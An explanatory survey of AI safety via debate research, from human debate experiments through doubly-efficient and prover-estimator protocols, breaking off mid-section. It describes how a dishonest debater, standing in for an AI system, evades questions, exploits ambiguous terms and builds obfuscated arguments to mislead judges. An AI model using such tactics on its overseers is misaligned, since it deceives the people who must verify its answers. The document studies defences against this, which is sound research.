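In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described debates between people that they organised at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than their judges. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One question asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts; the level stays the same. One debater defended the right answer and had to be honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer.

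The first judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They read debates with statements of up to 350 characters, and the researchers worried that these judges rushed. The team then tried more capable judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the right answer still didn't win reliably. For later debates, the team required judges to answer all five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

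In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often avoided the weak points of his argument. When an honest debater asked whether an iceberg of uneven density would still leave the water level unchanged, her opponent pretended not to understand and replied with a question. The researchers therefore made the debates more structured. In each round, each debater supported their position with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. The next round dealt with only one of the disputed objections, and the judge decided the debate based on the last round.

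The dishonest side then began to use ambiguous terms. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water needn't spill over. If the word includes the air, more displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. He could choose whichever meaning suited the objection he was answering.

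As a remedy, the team introduced cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions a copy of her opponent taken when he made the claim. The copy doesn't know which meaning he will need later. An AI system is easy to copy, and for human debaters the researchers suggested bringing in a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate. In theory, cross-examination lets a debate between players with unlimited computation settle more than the problems in PSPACE.

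Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes, but they didn't publish how often judges actually did. They also dropped an early plan to compare judges' answers after a debate with their answers before it or after a single explanation. We therefore know which tactics caused trouble, but not how often the honest side lost.

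In one debate, Barnes argued both sides of whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. On the honest side, she argued that it must, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. On the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where. Cross-examination doesn't help here, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is either.

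### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and said they had no solution. Both debaters know that an obfuscated argument contains an error, but neither can feasibly find it. Researchers had long known that perfect play may take too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language.

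Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. Nobody is known to have found the primes, but a computer can quickly show that the number is composite. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. If it is composite, it has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so he only has to rule out factors in that range. He splits the range at some number X and makes two claims:

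- There is no prime factor up to X.
- There is no prime factor between X and the square root.

Exactly one of these claims is false, because only the smaller of the two primes lies in the range. He chooses X so that the smaller prime is equally likely to be above or below X. The honest debater knows that one claim is false, but not which. If she could always tell, she could factor the number by repeating the question about a thousand times.

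So she has to guess. He does the same with the part she challenges, and she guesses again. After 20 rounds, the chance that the remaining part contains the factor is about 1 in a million. When a single number is left, he claims that it doesn't divide RSA-2048, which is almost certainly true. The judge checks this claim and sides with him.

His attack on her argument sounds much the same. She has to explain why her test for composite numbers is reliable, and the proof depends on a lemma. He says either the lemma or the rest of the proof must be wrong, though he can't tell which. The judge sees two long arguments, each with a critic who is sure it contains an error but can't point to one. Every step of the honest argument and almost every step of the dishonest one are correct, so spot checks rarely reveal the difference.

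Player 1 in the circuit game knows an accepted input, so an opponent who could read his memory would find it. In the debate about RSA-2048, neither debater has the factor in memory.

Barnes and Christiano don't think that this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so if nobody finds a mistake in hers, that counts for something. They also give a construction in formal logic, which works for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that nobody can settle and that is equally likely to be true or false. He then claims that A is true and that A implies F. One of these two claims must be false. To defend them, he picks two more such statements, B and C, and makes four claims, only one of which is false:

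| A | The other statement | The false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | B implies A |
| False | B is false | If B implies A, then A |
| True | C is true | C implies that A implies F |
| True | C is false | If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F |

Each of the four claims is false with probability 1/4. The dishonest debater can keep splitting claims this way, and after 20 rounds he has about a million, one of which is false. A judge who checks a thousand of them at random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false one. The method depends on a supply of statements that neither debater can settle, because if the honest debater knew whether A was true, she would know which half to challenge.

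The physics version is less exact. The dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right, has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. He argues that it is true and that it supports his answer, then defends both claims in the same way. After many rounds, either he is defending something true, or he has so many false assumptions to work with that almost anything follows.

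Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. In their examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, they saw no easier way to find the flaw than going through every claim.

Honest arguments can look as unwieldy as dishonest ones. Two honest arguments had grown to about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument worked out. For the lowest-level claims, the largest gap between the two sides' probabilities was 96 percent against almost 100 percent. A judge would often have to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano considered too much to ask.

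The evidence for this is informal. In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP, Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that people can win with obfuscated arguments. They had written some of these arguments and judged from reading them that the method would work with practice. She was pessimistic herself, but didn't think others should necessarily be convinced.

If the problem is real, debate can support only arguments in which a random search would probably find an error. Such an argument is either small or so robust that only many errors could make its conclusion false. Later protocols build on robustness. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that experts are often justified in being 90 percent sure of something even when they can't write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from having seen many similar cases.

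### Replies and other ways to score

One reader of *Debate update* suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that the honest one can quote any unsupported passage. Barnes replied that this works if the arguments are short enough to write down. With polynomial-time debaters, the method covers MA, the class of problems for which a polynomial-time judge who may toss coins can check a written proof of polynomial length. The goal of the 2018 proposal was to cover PSPACE. If the judge has time to check a proof of that length, debate is also largely unnecessary, because both sides can submit their proofs and an AI system trained to imitate a human checker can check them.

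Another reader suggested that the honest debater start a second debate about whether her opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes called this the obvious next step, but she expected the honest debater to have trouble explaining her suspicion. For example, after solving many problems both ways, a physicist may feel that a calculation with energies is cleaner than one with forces, but that feeling gives the judge nothing to check. The reader also asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments, but nobody had tested this systematically.

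The researchers had already changed the scoring to deal with other problems. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true. The honest debater says so, and her opponent says 99.99 percent. If the judge prefers whoever was closer to the truth, the overconfident debater wins 98 percent of the time. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, he gains 0.02 points on her when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, so on average he loses about 0.09.

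A debater could also give up a small part of her score to choose which claim the next round would examine. If she knows where the error is, she reaches it after a few such choices and wins back more than she gave up, but otherwise she keeps losing points. Scoring probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. Against an argument with one false claim in a million, an honest debater who gives the right probabilities comes out ahead on average, but only because of a large gain in about one debate in a million.

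*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on the same forum, proposes a different game, in which a debater can concede. After each statement, the judge decides whether it defeats the previous one. If it does, the speaker gains 1 point and the other debater loses 2. For example, the first AI system advises the judge to spend $100 on a kitten. The second objects that the judge may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends buying doughnuts for colleagues instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The second concedes, and both end with −1 point.

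The essay assumes that every dishonest statement has an honest refutation. Suppose a debater has just lost an argument and is considering replying with a convincing lie. The lie earns her 1 point. With probability p the debate then stops, and otherwise her opponent refutes the lie and she loses 2 points. On average she gets 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative if p is below one half, so she does better to concede. If she lost only 1 point for a refuted lie, she would get p on average, and lying would always be better than conceding.

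This calculation also shows why obfuscated arguments defeat the scoring. If her opponent finds a refutation with probability q and we ignore the chance that the debate stops, a lie scores 1 − 2q on average. That score is positive whenever he fails more than half the time, and he nearly always fails against a well-obfuscated argument.

A commenter on the essay, Rohin, argued that no scoring based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only stable outcome in the worst case, where every statement, honest or not, has a convincing reply. Nothing in the game then distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. The author accepted this and conceded he had given little reason to prefer his scoring to the usual zero-sum scoring. He still thought honest refutations might be easier to find than dishonest ones, in which case limited computing power could help the honest side.

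### When both sides choose from small circuits

Suppose each player chooses a circuit that can be described in s bits, and the two circuits then play the game against each other. Each player has about 2^s circuits to choose from, so we can picture the game as a table with a row for each of one player's circuits, a column for each of the other's, and the winner in each cell. A debate between two neural networks of fixed size is a game of this kind.

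A player may also choose a circuit at random, with any probabilities she likes. By John von Neumann's min-max theorem, every such table has a value v. She can mix her circuits so that she wins with probability at least v against each of his, and he can mix his so that she wins with probability at most v. In the game where she has to match a hidden bit, v is 1/2. Random choice therefore gives her one strategy to use against all opponents, but it guarantees a win only with probability v, which may be small.

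In general, the ideal mixture may involve so many circuits that nobody could write it down. In 1994, Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that a much shorter list is nearly as good. If the opponent has c circuits to choose from, a player can pick with equal probability from a list of k circuits and come within ε of the value, as long as

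k ≥ ln(c) / 2ε²

To prove this, we draw k circuits at random from the ideal mixture. Against any one opposing circuit, the chance that the list falls short of the value by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²). For k above the bound, this is less than 1/c. The chances for all c opposing circuits then add up to less than 1, so at least one list falls short by less than ε against every one of them. Like Nash's proof, this one is non-constructive.

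If the circuits have a million bits and ε is 0.1, about 35 million of the 2^1,000,000 possible circuits are enough. In the 128-bit circuit game, player 1 therefore doesn't need all 2¹²⁸ values of x. Some list of 35 million would keep player 2's chance of winning to about 10 percent or less, whichever million-bit circuit she uses. Player 2 could store fewer than 8,000 of the values in a circuit of that size. In other games, each item on the list may be a million-bit circuit, so the list fills about four terabytes. That is far more than either player's circuit can hold, so somebody else has to draw a circuit from the list before each game.

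Finding a good list is hard in general. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* (Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2008) studies games whose tables are too large to write out but whose cells a small circuit can compute. Computing the exact value of such a game can take exponential time. Approximating it to within a fixed error is as hard as any problem in S₂ᵖ, a complexity class defined by a short debate. Two debaters each give the judge one written statement without seeing the other's, and the one with the right answer must have a statement that wins against every statement the other could submit. S₂ᵖ contains NP, so a fast method for approximating the value would also solve every NP problem quickly.

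Fortnow and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds near-optimal strategies in polynomial time if it has a device that solves NP problems. Playing every QBF game perfectly would require a device that solves PSPACE problems, which is probably much more powerful. The limited game is easier because each player makes only one real choice, which circuit to use, however many moves that circuit then makes.

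The value of the limited game can be anywhere from 0 to 1 for the side that wins with unlimited computation:

| Game | Side that wins with unlimited computation | Its value with small circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the opposite of the opponent's last bit | The defender | 1 |
| Hex on a symmetric board | The first player | At least about 1/2 |
| The circuit game, if one-way functions exist | Player 2 | Close to 0 |

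The figure for Hex comes from strategy stealing. The first player can copy any mixture the second player uses, with slightly larger circuits, and do at least as well. Since their winning probabilities add up to 1, the first player's is at least about 1/2. If the circuits are large enough to store a full sequence of replies, the value is exactly 1 only when one of the circuits plays perfectly.

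## Doubly-efficient debate: claims whose defender can afford to win, 2023 to 2024

Whether the side that is right can win with limited computation depends on the rules of the game, and we can choose the rules of a debate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a preprint from November 2023 that appeared at a machine learning conference in July 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras gave rules under which an honest debater with limited computation can win. The rules work for any claim that a computation of manageable length can settle.

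Unlike the 2018 theorem, the new definition requires the honest debater to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The definition is called doubly efficient because the judge must also be efficient. With it, we can prove for a given set of rules that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the 2018 proposal had left as an empirical question.

### A program that asks people questions

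The debate is about the output of a program that both debaters and the judge can read. The program takes T steps. Most steps are mechanical, but some put a small yes-or-no question to the human-judgment oracle, a black box that stands for the human judge. The program may be written in plain English. One example in the paper is a plan for reviewing research on whether caffeine helps college students learn: find the studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks, and analyse the results. The oracle decides whether a study has a clear flaw.

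The correct answer is defined as the one the program gives when people answer all its questions. Finding it directly could take up to T human judgments. Only the judge's queries to the oracle go to real people. The debaters answer their own queries by predicting what a person would say, which takes no human time, and they may lie about these predictions.

During training, the debaters play against each other and people answer the judge's queries. After training, the debates continue without people, and users trust the first debater's answer unless the second objects.

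### Write it out, point to a step, check it

Alice claims that the program's output is yes, and Bob claims that it is no.

1. Alice writes out the whole run of the program, one line per step.
2. Bob points to a line that he says is wrong, and to the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The judge checks that line, using at most one query. If it is right, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

Suppose the program asks whether at least three of four studies are sound. It takes eight steps, and people would say that only studies 1 and 3 are sound. The correct answer is therefore no, and Alice has to lie:

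| Step | Instruction | Correct run | Alice's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask whether study 1 is sound | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Count the sound studies | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Ask whether study 2 is sound | No | **Yes** |
| 4 | Update the count | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Ask whether study 3 is sound | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Update the count | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | Ask whether study 4 is sound | No | No |
| 8 | Update the count and say whether it is at least 3 | No | Yes |

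Four of Alice's lines differ from the correct run, but only line 3 is a false step, because the other three follow correctly from her earlier lines. If Bob pointed to line 4, the judge would see that 1 + 1 = 2, and Alice would win. So Bob runs the program himself and points to the first line where the two runs differ. Everything before that line is correct, so the line itself must be wrong. Here he can stop after three steps, and he would never need more than eight. The judge asks one person about study 2, but would have needed four judgments without the debaters.

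More computing power wouldn't help Alice defend a wrong answer, because any run that ends in one contains a false step. It wouldn't help a dishonest Bob either, because a correct run has no false line for him to point to.

*Debate is efficient with your time* counts the bits that the judge reads in a debate of this kind about a circuit. For a circuit with s gates, the judge needs to read only log₂ s + 3 bits, which give the number of the disputed gate, its claimed output and its two inputs. That is 6 bits for eight gates and 23 for a million.

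In another version, Alice states only what is in the program's memory halfway through the run, rather than writing out the whole run, and Bob says which half contains the error. In the example, she says the count is 2 after step 4. Bob has 1, so he picks the first half. She says the count is 1 after step 2, and he agrees, so the error comes after that. She then says study 2 is sound at step 3, he disagrees, and the judge checks that step. This takes three rounds for eight steps and about 20 for a million.

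The 2018 proposal's debate about counting primes also worked by halving, but it required Bob to know counts that neither debater could compute. In doubly-efficient debate, he only needs to run the program.

### When people give different answers

People often disagree, so the paper's main theorem is about an oracle whose answers are random. If three quarters of people would say a study is flawed, the oracle gives that answer with probability 3/4. The program's output is then random too, and the theorem requires it to be correct with probability at least 2/3.

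At each step, Alice states the probability of a yes. Each debater then names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and keep only the fractional part. If Alice said 3/4, the run continues with a yes when the result is at most 3/4, and with a no otherwise. The result is uniformly random as long as one of them chooses at random, so Alice can't pick the answers that suit her.

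Bob can stop the debate at any step and challenge the probability Alice gave. The judge then asks many people that question and compares their answers with her figure. If the two are close, Alice wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last line of the run decides the winner.

Alice could still make errors at many steps, each too small to detect, and these might add up. The theorem therefore requires a bound K on the program's sensitivity, meaning that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability that the program outputs yes changes by at most Kδ. The paper contrasts averages with parity. If 1,000 people who would certainly answer no are each given a 0.1 percent chance of answering yes, the average hardly moves, but the number of yes answers is now odd with probability 43 percent.

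The published theorems give these costs, leaving out constant factors. S is the size of the program's memory, and l is the length of one question to the oracle:

| Version | Honest debater's steps | Judge's queries | Judge's time | Honest debater wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice writes out the run | T log T | Constant | l log T | Always |
| Alice gives halfway states | T log T | Constant | S log T | Always |
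| Random answers | K²T log T | K² | K² + l log T | With probability at least 3/5 |

The factor log T appears because writing down a position in a run of T steps takes about log T bits. Repeating the random version about 130 times and taking the majority answer would raise the probability of 3/5 to about 99 percent.

The number of queries doesn't grow with T, but the constant is large. With K = 1, the judge has to notice when Alice's probability is off by 1/600. The published protocol uses about 20 million human judgments to do this, so it would save work only if the program asked more questions than that. The researchers also checked a version of this theorem, with somewhat different constants, in Lean, a system for verifying proofs by computer.

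### Claims with a witness

Some claims are easy to check once somebody has found what complexity theorists call a witness, such as a factor of a number or a plan that achieves a goal. In this version of the debate, Alice first states a witness. The debaters then argue as before about a program that checks it.

The resource bounds are the same as without a witness. (For fixed answers, the theorem as printed gives the honest debater T steps, but its proof reuses the first protocol, which gives T log T.) These bounds don't include finding the witness, because the theorem assumes that an honest Alice already has it. An honest Bob needs nothing in advance, because he only has to check what Alice puts forward.

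Nash's proof is a witness for the claim that the first player can win at Hex on a 19 by 19 board, but nobody knows a short witness for the claim that opening in the centre wins.

The same problem arises with the unknown factors of RSA-2048. Suppose Alice claims, correctly, that the smaller factor is below some number X. That factor is a witness that a computer can check quickly, but Alice doesn't have it, so she loses. Bob's win therefore shows only that Alice had no valid witness, and one may still exist.

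### A proof that is also a strategy

Unlike Nash's proof for Hex, the proof for the first protocol in the table shows how the honest side can win, not just that it can. If the answer is yes, Alice runs the program and writes down what it does. If the answer is no, Bob runs the program and points to the first place where Alice's record differs from his run. Anyone who can run the program can follow these instructions.

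The guarantee also holds for a single honest strategy, because the honest debater follows the same instructions against every opponent. In the random version she must also estimate probabilities, but she does this by sampling her own predictions, so her strategy is still explicit.

Part of the reason is that the rules fix the form of the argument. In the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048, the dishonest debater chose to split the range of possible factors. Under the new rules, the debate would be about a fixed program that tests whether a number is prime. He would have to write out a run of that program, and his opponent could find the false step by running it herself.

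A known winning strategy may still be hard to learn. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* claims only that if training succeeds, the model should be able to argue honestly for the correct answer. The theorem doesn't show that training will succeed.

### Checking work done by other computers

The idea of an efficient prover comes from research on outsourcing computation. Suppose someone with a weak computer pays to have a program run on a strong one, and wants to check the result in much less time than the program takes. In general interactive proofs, the strong computer, called the prover, may need unlimited time to prove that the result is correct. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced proofs in which the prover also runs in polynomial time, now called doubly-efficient interactive proofs.

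*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) studies a client that gives the same job to several computers. In this approach, called refereed delegation, the client gets the correct answer as long as at least one computer is honest. If two computers disagree, they can search for the first step where their runs differ, much as Alice and Bob do, and the client carries out that step. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and reports that it was practical on commercial cloud servers. In *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts*, the referee is a program on a blockchain.

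Debate includes steps that only people can decide. Many single-prover proofs rely on the mathematical form of every step, which a black box such as human judgment lacks. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover method works for all programs that query an oracle. If one wrong answer can change the output, a judge without a second debater has to check every answer. In the example with four studies, a single lie was enough to change the output. A judge who checked one answer at random would have found the lie only a quarter of the time, but Bob knew where it was.

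Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the program is robust, meaning its output stays the same when a small share of the answers are wrong. If the program tolerates errors in 1 percent of the answers, a lying prover has to falsify more than 1 percent to change the output, and a judge who checks 200 answers at random will find at least one false answer about 87 percent of the time. The prover must commit to all its answers first, so it can't change them after learning which ones the judge will check.

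Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Doubly-efficient debate allows the opponent to be far more powerful, as long as the honest debater can run the program. But it still assumes that one debater is truthful, and its theorems guarantee nothing if neither follows the honest strategy.

### Claims that remain too expensive

The honest debater has to carry out every step of the program, and in most versions she also has to write every step down. She can do this only if T is not too large. For example, she could defend a claim about who wins from any position in four-row Chomp, even on bars with thousands of columns, because a laptop can work through all the positions.

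For hard QBFs and general Hex positions, T is exponentially large with every known method. The halving version still saves the judge time, because debating a search through the 2²⁰⁰ leaves of a formula with 200 bits takes only about 200 rounds, and each state is small. But the honest debater would have to carry out the whole search, so, as in the 2018 theorem, she would have a winning strategy she can't follow.

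The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human answers accurately, which the researchers admit may be too optimistic. In their slides on *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, they add that debaters may exploit questions people systematically get wrong. The protocol doesn't protect against this, because it treats whatever people would say as correct.

### Do useful tasks break into steps that people can judge?

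Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras argue that the problems their theorems cover are probably the most important ones for overseeing AI. In these problems, an AI system proposes a plan and justifies it in a long series of steps, and people could check every step if they had the time. The caffeine review fits this description well, because researchers already write down their criteria for including studies and people can judge each study separately.

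A legal contract, the paper's main motivating example, is a harder case. The judge's time grows with l, the length of a question. If a definition on page 3 changes the meaning of a clause on page 90, the question has to include both. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same research, describes how Robert Moses gained enormous power by drafting New York laws whose effects the legislators didn't notice. A judge who saw only one phrase from such a law might also miss its effect.

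Disagreement between people causes more trouble. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and is acceptable only if every passage is. If the chance that people approve each passage falls from 100 to 99.9 percent, the chance that they approve the whole contract falls to 37 percent. K is therefore about 1,000, and the published protocol would need about 20 trillion judgments, although people could judge every passage themselves with 1,000.

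Asking 101 people about each passage and taking the majority makes the program much less sensitive. If at least 90 percent of people agree about every passage, K falls below 4. Even then, the protocol's constants lead to up to about 320 million judgments, far more than the 101,000 needed to ask all 101 people about every passage. A practical version could use looser checks, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that the honest debater wins. When everyone gives the same answers, one judgment is enough, so for contracts the saving depends heavily on how much people agree.

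The hardest cases are those in which an AI system knows the answer but has no argument that people can follow. The post offers a partial reply. Human judgment and the AI's reasoning are both computations, and on a widely held view, any reasonable kind of computer can simulate any other with only a polynomial slowdown. So if an AI system can solve a problem in t steps, there should be a version of the solution that people can judge step by step, with a length polynomial in t. But the polynomial could be t¹⁰⁰, as the post notes. Ten steps would then become 10¹⁰⁰, so an argument that people can judge may exist but be far too long for anyone to write.

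This could easily happen with knowledge a model has picked up from its training data. If the model learned a rule of thumb from a trillion words of text, an argument that goes back through the text would have about a trillion steps for a single question. One commenter on the post mentions a model that translates a language after seeing texts only in that language. If AI's advantage lies mostly in such knowledge, as Lechner and colleagues expect, the theorems may not cover many of the questions people would most want help with. The method of Chen and colleagues also needs a description of the program, and they list tasks that people don't know how to do as an open problem.

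A debate could instead start from the AI's own short argument and expand only the steps that the debaters dispute, but the simplest version of this approach is again vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

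## Recursive debate for arguments that tolerate errors, 2025 to 2026

In a recursive debate, each round splits one claim into subclaims and continues with one of them, until a person can judge what is left. Neither debater has to write out the full argument, but a dishonest Alice can use obfuscated arguments. Two protocols from 2025 and 2026 let an honest Bob respond to such arguments without finding the error in them himself, but they require Alice to use arguments that a few errors can't overturn.

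### Bob gives probabilities

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the first protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims. A rule known to both debaters determines the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims.
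3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities picks one combination, and the rule turns it into an answer to the claim. If this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains points, and if it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters go back to step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
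6. After d splits, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice again gains or loses points, depending on how far off Bob's probability was and whether she named the right direction.

The debate is a zero-sum game between Alice and Bob. Alice must answer the final question without seeing the rest of the debate, so that she can't adapt her answer to how the debate reached that question.

In earlier recursive debates, Bob chose which subclaim to challenge and lost if he chose a true one. In the newer version, Alice has to show that Bob's probabilities are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer, who may not be able to find a bug but can often say where bugs are likely and ask for tests there.

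Suppose Alice uses the trick with the composite number. She claims that it is prime and splits the range of possible factors into two halves. Bob knows that exactly one half contains a factor, so he gives probability 1/2 to each of the two possibilities. One subclaim is false in every draw, which agrees with his opening statement that the number is certainly not prime. Alice knows no more than Bob about whichever half she picks, so on average she gains nothing by calling his probability too high or too low. After 20 splits, the person almost certainly finds no factor, which would have won Alice the older debate. In the new debate, Bob had already put the chance of a factor at one in a million, so she gains a millionth of a point.

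### What honesty earns

The rewards depend on the argument's stability, ρ. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, his probability for the conclusion is off by at most ρε. Alice's opening reward is 1/ρ^(d+1) if a draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. The maximum reward is 1/ρ^d for the first split and grows by a factor of ρ each round, reaching 1 point for the person's judgment.

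In one example, a claim is true if more than half of 60 studies support it. Forty of them do, and Alice answers yes. For this argument, ρ is 4. With a single split, the opening reward is 1/16, the split is worth up to 1/4, and the person's judgment up to 1. If Bob honestly gives a probability of 100 percent, Alice gets only 1/16.

Suppose he says 0 percent instead. She loses the opening reward and says his probability is too low. If his probabilities for the studies then make the claim come out true, they contradict his 0 percent, and she gains 1/4. To avoid this, his probabilities must make at least 10 of the 40 supporting studies come out wrong in every draw. His probability for at least one of the 40 is then off by 25 percentage points or more. She picks that study, the person confirms it supports the claim, and she gains at least 1/4. If he mixes the two approaches, she still expects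 at least 1/4 in total, so he would have done better to be honest.

The same reasoning applies with more splits. When Bob passes an error down a level, it shrinks by a factor of at most ρ while the stakes grow by a factor of ρ, so he can't reduce the penalty for a lie by spreading it over smaller subclaims.

He can if the argument is less stable than the rewards assume. Suppose only 50 of 99 studies support the claim. Bob says that one of the 50 doesn't really support it, and that each is equally likely to be the one. The claim then comes out false in every draw, though he is off by only 2 percentage points on each of those 50. With the same rewards as before, Alice gets 0.02 points for this argument, less than the 0.0625 she would get from an honest Bob, even though her claim is true and she knows the answer for every study.

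Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because the protocol can't tell such an argument from a false one in which nobody can find the error. Alice needs only one stable argument for her claim, and it doesn't matter if others are unstable. Their two main results are these:

- Completeness: suppose Alice has an argument in which every split has stability ρ or better, and she can answer every subclaim. Then she has one strategy with an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against every Bob, however powerful.
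- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's, some strategy of Bob's keeps her average reward below c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using a larger circuit.

An Alice who is right about 80 percent of questions therefore gets at most about 80 percent of the reward a fully honest one can get. Soundness doesn't require stable arguments, so an honest Alice can lose her reward because of an unstable argument, but a dishonest one gains nothing from it. If the conditions for completeness fail on at most a small share ε of questions, and training comes close enough to a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader, her share of wrong answers is below 5ε.

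Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement. The technical work impressed her, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for recursive methods. Her caution seems right, since the protocol stops dishonest debaters from gaining from obfuscation but doesn't help an honest debater whose only argument is delicate.

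### An estimator that Alice can't exploit

Bob's probabilities can be wrong as long as Alice can't gain from the errors. The proof requires that this particular Alice be unable to distinguish his probabilities from the truth. If we draw answers from Bob's probabilities for many questions, any quick test that uses Alice's strategy must give nearly the same average result on those answers as on the true ones. Her reward is one such test, so on average she gets almost nothing beyond the opening reward.

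To construct such an estimator, Bob starts with any probabilities and looks for a test that distinguishes them from the truth. For example, Alice may be able to pick out a group of subclaims that Bob gives a probability of 70 percent, although 90 percent of them are true. Bob then adds a correction that raises his probabilities for this group. Each correction brings his probabilities closer to the truth by at least a fixed amount, so he needs at most about 2^q/δ² corrections to reach the point where no test has an advantage greater than δ, and he stops there. His finished strategy consists of the first guess and the corrections, and he can compute each correction by running Alice's strategy.

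Choosing the corrections requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run this procedure. Like Nash's proof for Hex, theirs shows that a strategy exists without giving a practical way to find it, but theirs also limits how large the strategy has to be. Training would have to find the estimator, and they recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice so that he can adapt to her current strategy.

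The limit on the size of Bob's circuit can far exceed the size of the whole debate tree. Leaving out constant factors, the limit is q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² gates, where n is the length of the question and each gate may run Alice's strategy. Suppose she splits every claim into 6 subclaims for five rounds, with ρ = 4, and we set η to 1 percent of her honest reward. The formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ gates times n, although the tree has only 7,776 final subclaims. Because η has to be smaller than the honest reward, the limit grows roughly like ρ^(2d), while the tree grows like q^d. On deep trees, the guarantee therefore saves work over checking the full tree only if ρ² is less than q, and q has to stay small because of the factor 2^(3q). A much smaller estimator might do as well in practice, but the proof doesn't show that.

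### The error in the 2025 version

The June 2025 preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which are Bob's probabilities for each subclaim given the answers already drawn for earlier ones. It required the conclusion to change little whenever all these probabilities were off by at most ε. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found that this definition made the main theorem wrong. They corrected the definition, and the July 2026 version lists them as authors. The new definition limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability, whatever the other answers are.

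The difference matters when Bob's errors occur together. Suppose 99 studies all support a claim, and the claim needs a majority of them to be right. If Bob may give each study only a 1 percent chance of being wrong, regardless of what he has drawn so far, then 50 will almost never be wrong at once. By the old definition, this argument is almost perfectly stable.

But Bob can also say there is a 1 percent chance that all 99 studies are wrong together. His overall probability for each study is still off by only 1 percentage point, and now his probability for the conclusion is off by 1 point too. If he picks 50 studies at random to be wrong together, he can move his probability for the conclusion by almost 2 points. His conditional probabilities are far from the truth only after a draw in which a study came out wrong. Such draws are rare, so Alice seldom gets a chance to exploit these errors.

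Joint errors also mean that ρ can't be less than 1 if the answers can change the conclusion at all. Bob can take any set of answers that would reverse the conclusion and make them all wrong together with probability ε. The main theorem of 2025 required ρ = 1/2, so that errors would halve at each step from the subclaims up to the main claim. Under the corrected definition, errors can at best stay the same size.

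### Stability as a linear program

While correcting the proof, the researchers noticed that stability is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known in complexity theory. This led to a simpler protocol, which Li and colleagues published in 2026.

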